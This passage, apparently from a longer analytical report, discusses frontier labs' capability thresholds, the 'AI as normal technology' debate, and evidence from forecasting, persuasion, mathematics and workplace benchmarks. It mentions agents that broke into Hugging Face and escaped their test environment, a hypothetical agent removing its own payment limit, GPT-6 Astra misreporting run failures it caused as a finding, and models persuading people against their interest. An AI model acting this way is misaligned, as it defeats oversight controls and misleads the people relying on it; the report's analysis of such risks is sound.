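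Under these thresholds, the intent to cause harm can come from a person or from the model itself. The lower biology threshold concerns people who want a weapon but lack the skill to make one. For computer security, OpenAI also considers what a model might do against its developers' wishes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, notes that computer security is the only one of the three domains that triggers safeguards against misalignment, and criticizes OpenAI for not specifying what it would do at a Critical threshold. That omission became important in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that an upcoming model might have reached that level in computer security. Concern about this one domain, together with the attack on Hugging Face, was enough to affect how the company developed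 its models.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" in a similar way. In April, the company added another kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, in some domains. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, the same revision combined the rules for misalignment with those for AI research. The analysis also criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgment.

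Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets separate thresholds for AI that helps with known chemical and biological weapons, AI that helps with new ones, and AI that greatly speeds up research. The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, of February 2026, separates the safeguards Anthropic will adopt alone from those it recommends for the whole industry.

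Choosing the domains takes judgment, as does choosing the weights in a single score for intelligence. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate domain in April 2025, whereas Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. Bostrom and Sotala both list social manipulation, so they would presumably side with Google DeepMind.

Separate thresholds are at least practical. A company can test whether a model breaks into a well-defended network, but there is no agreed test for general superiority. Separate thresholds also identify a model that is dangerous in one domain and mediocre elsewhere, which the "Levels of AGI" grid can miss. Their weakness is that abilities can combine. A model could stay below every threshold and still be dangerous if it were just good enough at hacking to steal money, persuasive enough to hire a technician and knowledgeable enough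 about biology to direct the technician's work.

The thresholds also only partly fit Sotala's analysis, because they mostly measure the model's capabilities, whereas he compares those capabilities with society's defences. OpenAI's computer security thresholds reflect defences to some extent, since a "well-defended" target in 2026 is harder to break into than one in 2020. But OpenAI's lower biology threshold compares the model's help with the tools that people had in 2021. If governments closed their vaccine factories, a model just below that threshold would become more dangerous but remain below it.

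## The view that being smarter does not by itself bring power

The companies' thresholds mostly measure what a model can do. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it matters much more what people let it do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal but remained tools under human control. They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that this will give machines power over people. Their case does not depend on the argument Samuel made to Wiener in 1960, that machines are no threat because they have no will.

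### Power and intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically very similar to their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. This greater power comes from accumulated knowledge and tools. Drawings that rank mice, apes, people and future machines by intelligence therefore leave out most of what made people powerful.

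Narayanan and Kapoor divide the usual fear into two steps, first that more capable AI gains more power, and then that powerful AI escapes human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to ensure that a powerful machine would have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by limiting what a capable system can access and do.

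*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, asks where people got their technology if not from intelligence. Early humans had brains much like ours for a very long time without building a steam engine, so intelligence is not enough for power. But chimpanzees have had just as long and never built one, so intelligence is probably necessary. An AI also starts with an advantage over early humans, because its training data include much of what people have learned and written down since. The reply concedes that the most powerful people are not the cleverest, but points out that they hire clever people. Bostrom thought a rich AI could do the same.

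Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people working with AI. The reply objects that this is true almost by definition, since any improvement in the AI also improves the team. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov argued for years that a person with a computer would beat the best computer alone. According to the reply, the person had become useless to the team by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but attribute it to speed, which they think matters in few other kinds of work. Where speed does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. The Riemann proof only partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A mathematician and Claude worked on it together, but by the mathematician's account Claude was well ahead near the end.

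### From invention to everyday use

Even a brilliant model changes little until people use it. In slides for a talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into stages:

1. **Invention.** Researchers develop a new method or capability, such as large language models.
2. **Innovation.** Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. **Early adoption.** Individuals start to use the products, for example to make simple apps.
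4. **Adaptation.** People and organisations change how they work to take advantage of the technology. Narayanan's example is extreme personalisation, which presumably means software made for a single user.

The last two stages together are called diffusion. A benchmark measures only the first stage, and each later stage has its own delays. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he expects the whole process to take "decades, not months or years".

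Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors do serious harm, because a system will have to work well on less important tasks before anyone trusts it with important decisions. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and is now ahead on safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company had to sell it.

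Many people can also adopt a technology but use it only a little. According to a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. An August 2026 opinion column in Business Standard, *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, cites a global survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI every day and only 6% used agents.

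The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Software should be the hardest case for the argument that being smarter does not by itself bring power, because programmers adopted AI early and can deliver their product over the internet. But somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it, so much of a gain at one stage can be lost before the next. A 30% rise in releases is still large for one tool, and the gap may narrow if agents also take over the checking.

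Deciding what to build can take a lot of work. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

Productivity in the wider American economy shows no obvious surge either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. This fits slow diffusion, but it is weak evidence because many things besides AI affect productivity.

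All of this bears on jobs and economic growth more than on danger. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. For deliberate attacks, they argue instead that defenders can use AI too and that society can prepare. Slow adoption may weaken that argument if hospitals take longer than criminals to start using new tools.

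### Control outside the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can make a model safe just by training it to behave well. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether that person is a marketer or a fraudster. They would put most of the protection in email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which already work against human fraudsters.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to a machine that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers. The company can give the agent access to one account and nothing else, which computer security specialists call least privilege. It can delay each payment for a day so that staff can reverse it, and install a circuit breaker that stops all payments if the total passes a fixed limit. It can also audit the payments regularly for errors too small to trip the breaker.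 The company can do all this without knowing what goal the agent is pursuing. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on a person approving every action, because that person would soon approve without looking, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

These protections work only if the agent cannot get around them. An agent that is good enough at computer security might remove its own payment limit, much as the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from their test environment. So external control still depends partly on the agent's ability, at least in computer security.

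### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor back their view of human ability with two predictions. They write that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". In forecasting, they are especially confident that AI won't outperform teams of people with simple automated tools. They set no deadline for either prediction, and admit that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings, such as overconfidence when forecasting or impatience when persuading.

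Their reason is what statisticians call irreducible error. Nobody, however intelligent, can predict fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time on average. If elections and wars depend on chance to a similar degree, and trained people already predict them nearly as well as anyone could, greater intelligence could improve those predictions only slightly.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has tested AI against people for over two years. In each season a team of ten professional forecasters answers the same questions as a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus scores forecasts on a logarithmic scale, giving higher scores to forecasts that assigned a higher probability to what happened. If the professionals gave 60% to an event that happened and the bots gave it 49%, the bots would score about −20 on that question. The table shows the bots' average scores against the professionals, from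 *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bots' average score | Statistically significant lead for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals led the bots by 0.26 points last summer, which is effectively a tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but people took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

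AI did even better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). But a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

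A third comparison points the same way. The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up. The institute had earlier projected that this would happen in mid-2027, a projection that *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that many of the benchmark's questions concern share prices, temperatures and other long series of data, which suit AI better than an unprecedented political crisis would. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in making it. Metaculus's questions are also broader than the prediction, since they cover science, technology and health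 as well as geopolitics.

Read literally, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far. AI has caught up with trained teams but has not meaningfully outperformed them. People may already be close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, in which case the bots would stay roughly where they are, or the bots may still be improving and the tie may last only a season or two. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its professionals by mid-2027, so the next few seasons should help to show which explanation is right.

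How much anyone could improve on the best human forecasters probably depends on the question. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that a genius who really understood AI and economics might predict very accurately whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, because chance may play little part in the answer, unlike in a sports match. Questions like the one about jobs may matter more to governments, and forecasts about them take longer to check.

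Forecasting already provides some evidence against the view that speed matters in few domains besides chess. Telling the Future reports that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take the forecaster a week. One company's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. Forecasting an election doesn't require fast reactions, but reading a hundred times as much may still help.

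AI seems to be weaker at conditional forecasts, which can help someone choose what to do. These estimate what would follow from a given event, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts still thought it was behind the best superforecasters. A machine planning to gain power would need to predict the results of its own actions, which ordinary forecasting contests do not test.

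### The persuasion prediction

The second half of the prediction is harder to test, since it is rarely ethical to persuade people to harm themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, an earlier study of language models. In some, people only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to the AI. In others, the AI tried to get them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway.

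*AI is Not Normal Technology* considers the prediction already close to refuted and cites *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a 2025 paper by Salvi and colleagues. They had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4, on topics such as school uniforms, and measured how much each participant's opinion changed. Some opponents received a few personal facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponents about 64% of the time, leaving out ties. Without them, its advantage was not statistically significant. But the experiment met neither condition of the prediction, because participants lost nothing by changing their minds about school uniforms and the human opponents had no training in persuasion.

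In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz. A persuader, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with them during the quiz and tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The human persuaders could earn money by succeeding. People followed the model's advice about eight percentage points more often than the human persuaders' advice, and they earned less when the model argued for wrong answers.

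This is evidence against the prediction, because the participants acted against their own financial interest and the model was better than the human persuaders at getting them to do so. Like most victims of fraud, they did not know they were doing it. However, the stakes were small, and the human persuaders were motivated but not trained. An experienced fraudster might have done better than both them and the model. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the result probably understates what current models can do.

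The reply also mentions suicides that people have linked to chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after a chatbot may have encouraged him. These cases suggest that conversations with an AI can contribute to terrible decisions, but they don't show whether a determined person could have persuaded the same people to do the same things.

### Giving machines authority

The more serious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a machine may not need to seize power, because people may gradually hand it over, as in one of Sotala's scenarios. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that people have begun to give AI consequential work without waiting for a long record of reliability. Its examples are people who let AI answer their messages without reading the replies, and the Pentagon's request to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes".

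Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not cover the Pentagon example, because they exclude military AI, which they say involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. Excluding it is sensible in an essay, but it is a large omission from a general claim about safety, and it would also leave out Wiener's war-game machine.

In civilian life, Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to discourage recklessness, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good for business. They admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from beginning to end. Their own examples suggest that markets discourage recklessness better when harm can be traced to the company that caused it. When a self-driving car hits someone, it is clear whose car it was. Social media companies also use a kind of AI, to choose what people see, but the harms they cause are hard to prove, and Narayanan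 and Kapoor think competition has arguably made matters worse there for that reason. An agent that quietly gives bad advice to millions of people would be more like social media, because its harms would also be hard to trace.

They also consider a company so large that its failure would cause much else to fail. If one agent controlled almost every consumer device, an error could destroy data all over the world, and the company's later bankruptcy would not make up for the loss. They propose preventing such concentration, with regulation where markets fail. This is a good answer if governments act on it, so their optimism depends on political choices at least as much as on the nature of the technology.

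### What would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor have made their general view difficult to refute. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they acknowledge that it can look almost tautological, and they criticise readers who accepted it because one new model was disappointing. By the same reasoning, one impressive model should not count against it. Evidence for or against the view has to come mainly from how people use AI.

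Their view would be seriously weakened if hospitals, banks or power companies widely let agents make important decisions within months of a model's release, without first testing them on less important work. It would also be seriously weakened if an AI gained money or computing power that its operators had not given it and kept them despite serious efforts to stop it. The narrower prediction would fail if bots beat trained teams at geopolitical forecasting by a clear margin for several seasons, or if AI outdid professional salespeople or fraudsters at getting people to act seriously against their own interests.

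People who expect intelligence to bring power should lower their confidence if much more capable models still only match the professionals in two or three years. It would also count against their view if ordinary limits, such as restricted accounts and circuit breakers, repeatedly stopped agents that tried to exceed their authority. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) offers a test that both sides accepted in advance. Kapoor wrote it with people behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress towards superintelligence. They agreed that, unless strong AGI arrives first, AI will keep failing at some routine tasks and be unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability until at least the end of 2029.

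## How far superiority in one domain extends to others

Kapoor and his opponents from AI 2027 agreed that AI would probably keep failing at some routine tasks for several years. That was easy to believe eight months ago, when AI still struggled with research mathematics, but it is more surprising now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis. If skill carried over easily from one domain to another, an AI this good at mathematics should seldom fail at routine work. Its failures there are therefore some of the best evidence on the first inference, from winning at a task to being more capable in general.

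### The mathematical record of 2025 and 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of the 48 hardest problems in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). GPT-5 Pro reached 13% that autumn, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% the following spring, according to its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Part of the rise comes from an audit that corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

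Open problems are a better test of whether AI outdoes mathematicians than benchmark problems, whose answers somebody already knows. In the first half of 2025, AI barely outdid mathematicians on open problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve on 67 research problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of the improvements in a few months.

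The results of 2026 were of another order.

| 2026 | Result | Who or what found it |
|---|---|---|
| May | The unit distance conjecture, on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, is false | An internal OpenAI model |
| By July | The Jacobian conjecture, on when one polynomial function can reverse another, is false in three or more dimensions | People using Anthropic's Fable |
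| September | The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down | An internal OpenAI model |
| October | Solutions or progress on 372 problems, in 722 manuscripts | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Levent Alpöge and Claude |

The first two results are counterexamples, each a single example that refutes a general claim. A counterexample may be far easier to check than to find. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the new counterexample was extremely quick to verify, and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

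The Navier–Stokes result was the first AI proof to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported rumours among mathematicians about the proof's origins, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. The day after its October release of 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

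The Riemann proof came in two stages. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how a staff member had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude failed but improved a related result. Under the hypothesis, all of the zeta function's important zeros lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Alpöge then worked with Claude for about six weeks on the full proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis about a wider family of functions. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Alpöge published it as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

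### Why checkable answers suit reinforcement learning

Mathematics is unusual in that a program can check an answer without knowing how anyone found it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof shows how a developer can exploit this. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a separate DeepMind system for geometry solved a fourth. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) describes the method, which resembles AlphaZero's:

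1. DeepMind translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean.
2. AlphaProof attempted to prove them, and Lean accepted or rejected each attempt.
3. Training strengthened whatever had led to an accepted proof.
4. When AlphaProof met a hard new problem, it generated millions of similar problems and practised on those first.

The proof checker Lean can grade an AI's mathematical proofs automatically, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game. It can check millions of attempts quickly, and confident or elegant writing doesn't affect the grade. Human graders are slower, and a model trained to please them may learn to write proofs that only sound right.

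Checking also helps after training. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. In 300 independent attempts, it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and the proof checker Lean can identify the valid proof. Without a checker, somebody would have to read 300 arguments, nearly all of them wrong. A 1% success rate would be useless in surgery, because a surgeon gets only one attempt.

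Mathematicians can accept a proof without understanding it, if programs can check it. The Fields medallist James Maynard pointed out that nobody yet fully understands the Riemann proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians accept it because several independent programs have checked it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of those programs have themselves been proven never to accept a false proof. A hospital has no equivalent program for checking treatment plans, so it would be foolish to adopt a plan that nobody understood.

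In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, business professor Ethan Mollick describes a task whose result is much harder to check. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments are planning. It then read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. This is impressive, but it will take a year to find out whether the business makes $20,000, so developers can't run the experiment millions of times, and luck may explain any single result.

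AI models no longer need specialised training to be good at mathematics. Google DeepMind entered Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model, in the 2025 Olympiad, and it solved five of the six problems. A mathematician told Dong-A Ilbo that AlphaProof is slow because it has to prove any theorem that Lean's library lacks, whereas the general model can cite known theorems as people do. AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, but the model that solved the Olympiad problems could also summarise a contract. This shows that one model can have both skills, but not that improving one improves the other.

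### Do a model's scores move together?

One way to look for such a connection is to give many models many tests and see whether those that score high on one test also tend to score high on the others. Psychologists have done this with people for more than a century, using factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain a large set of scores. The numbers in this table are invented.

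| Model | Hidden factor | Mathematics | Coding | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| B | 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 3 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| D | 4 | 90 | 80 | 70 |

One number for each model, its value on the factor, reproduces all twelve scores. The mathematics score is 10 plus 20 times the factor, the coding score is 20 plus 15 times the factor, and the planning score is 30 plus 10 times the factor. The multipliers are called loadings, and they measure how strongly each test depends on the factor. In practice, researchers have only the scores and must estimate the factor and the loadings from them. Real scores never fit this neatly. If model D got 45 in planning, the score predicted from the factor would be off by 25 points. If many models had similar errors, researchers would add a second factor to account for them.

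Early studies found that language models that did well on one test tended to do well on others, but disagreed about how many factors explained this. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, fitted the results better than one. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that one component accounted for about 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, gave the strongest support for a general factor, based on 591 models and 12 tests, but cautioned that it might reflect what the models had learned rather than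 intelligence.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index starts from the assumption that one number per model is enough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The index uses the values that best fit all the published scores. For example, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 160 should score about 73%. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks.

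The drawback is that the formula implies a model ahead on one benchmark should be ahead on all of them. Epoch AI has shown in several ways that this is only roughly true. After removing the main factor from a set of scores, Epoch AI (2025) found a second one that it called "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models scored highly on it because they were good at working as agents but relatively weak at mathematics and vision. Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for some domains. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

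### What a common factor can and cannot explain

Language models' scores in different domains would rise together even if the skills had no influence on each other. Newer and larger models have had more computing power, more data and better training methods, and developers now train them on mathematics, code and office work alike. Height, vocabulary and running speed likewise rise together in children from four to fourteen. Factor analysis would find one strong factor, age, even though teaching a child new words does not make the child taller.

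The comparison with children also explains why one factor can account for most of the variation across models and still be of little use for comparing the best ones. Among ten-year-olds, height is a poor guide to vocabulary. Studies that include hundreds of models of all sizes mostly measure the difference between weak and strong ones. Frontier models are all strong, so they differ mostly in ways the factor leaves out. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) compared the two models on nine benchmarks from autumn 2026. GPT-6 Astra led on five and Fable 5.1 on four.

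In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether getting better at mathematics improves a model's other abilities. They examined more than 20 publicly available models trained to reason, and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics did not improve much elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. When it learned by reinforcement learning, some of the gain carried over to other domains. When it learned by imitating worked solutions, it often got worse at other things. Transfer therefore depends on the training method as well as on how good the model becomes. The models were small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may behave differently.

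The most surprising recent case is in robotics. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, and beat most of the AI systems that engineers had built specifically to control robots, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The article adds that the model also improved on tasks it had never explicitly trained on. This counts against Goldfeder and colleagues' forecast that specialised systems will keep outdoing general ones, and it is hard to reconcile with a strict version of Moravec's paradox. But GPT-6 Astra, which holds the record in mathematics, scored only 29.8% on the same test, so mathematical ability alone does not explain Fable 5.2's result.

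### How AI does at real work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's jobs. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried using AI for three of his tasks. Claude Code built a working web interface for an economic model, but Epoch AI described it as too full of errors and gaps to be usable. AI also failed the other two tasks.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) extended the test to five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research. It graded the results against a checklist of what Epoch AI would expect from an employee, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgment.

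One failure is especially relevant to the first inference. While running a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. A human researcher who could solve nearly every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4 would surely have wondered whether the limit had caused the failures.

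In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leading models, were roughly level on the Capabilities Index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that having a model check its own work would not solve the problem.

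No model met the standard on any task, but Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task. If Epoch AI drops every task that AI learns to do, AI will always fail the tasks that are left. Epoch AI is also one small research group whose work is not typical of most jobs. But the 17-point gap doesn't depend on where anyone sets the standard, and it shows that two models with the same index score can differ greatly in how useful they are to an employer.

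### The Remote Labor Index and GDPval

Two larger tests cover more kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 real freelance projects in 23 domains, such as architecture, animation, audio and web apps. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's work on the same project, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. The score is the share of projects in which a client would find the AI's work at least as good.

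OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American economic output. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work. Other professionals compare the AI's result with a person's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons the AI wins or ties.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
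|---|---|---|
| What the AI receives | A client's brief and files for a whole project | One self-contained task with the files it needs |
| Best score at launch | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5's score at launch | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| A later score | 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5 | 83%, for GPT-5.4 |

The two tests, published about a month apart in the autumn of 2025, both compared AI with professionals. GPT-5 equalled the professionals two times in five on one test and hardly ever on the other, but this difference doesn't mean that either test was wrong. According to Scale AI, the few freelance projects that AI managed at first were mostly ones it could create from scratch, such as sound effects, logos and written reports. It failed at complex editing and at following precise briefs with many steps. A long project also gives a model more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. If a model has an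 80% chance of completing each of ten parts successfully, and the parts are independent, it will complete the whole project only about 11% of the time.

Epoch AI's February 2026 report *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* concluded that progress on tests like GDPval should correspond to greater economic usefulness, but that their tasks were too self-contained to indicate full automation. Much of a job is working out what needs to be done, whereas GDPval's tasks are already defined. OpenAI has since moved to a second version with longer assignments, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

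In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that GDPval gives too much weight to domains where nobody will pay for the best models. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in eleven domains, including chip design, computer security, biology and finance. They deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first overall, yet they call it bad at software engineering. Their choice of domains is sensible for investors who want to know what frontier models are worth, but a local government official would want different weights.

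All these scores are rising. Fable 5 scored more than six times as high on the Remote Labor Index as the best system did at the index's launch, and Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable. The evidence from real work therefore supports a claim about how far ability in one domain currently exceeds ability in others, but it is poor evidence that the gap will last.

### ARC-AGI-3 and learning in unfamiliar settings

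A model might do well at many kinds of work because its developers trained it on all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, built ARC-AGI-3 to test how well models handle unfamiliar tasks. It consists of simple visual games that have no instructions, use no language and need no specialist knowledge. The player has to explore, work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win.

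The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark scores an AI on games by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number taken by people seeing the game for the first time. The benchmark squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions, so an AI that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 gets 25% for the level. An AI that wins only after many random actions therefore scores close to zero. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while frontier models scored below 1% as of March 2026.

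Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. He called it a substantial advance in how efficiently a model learns to deal with an unfamiliar environment.

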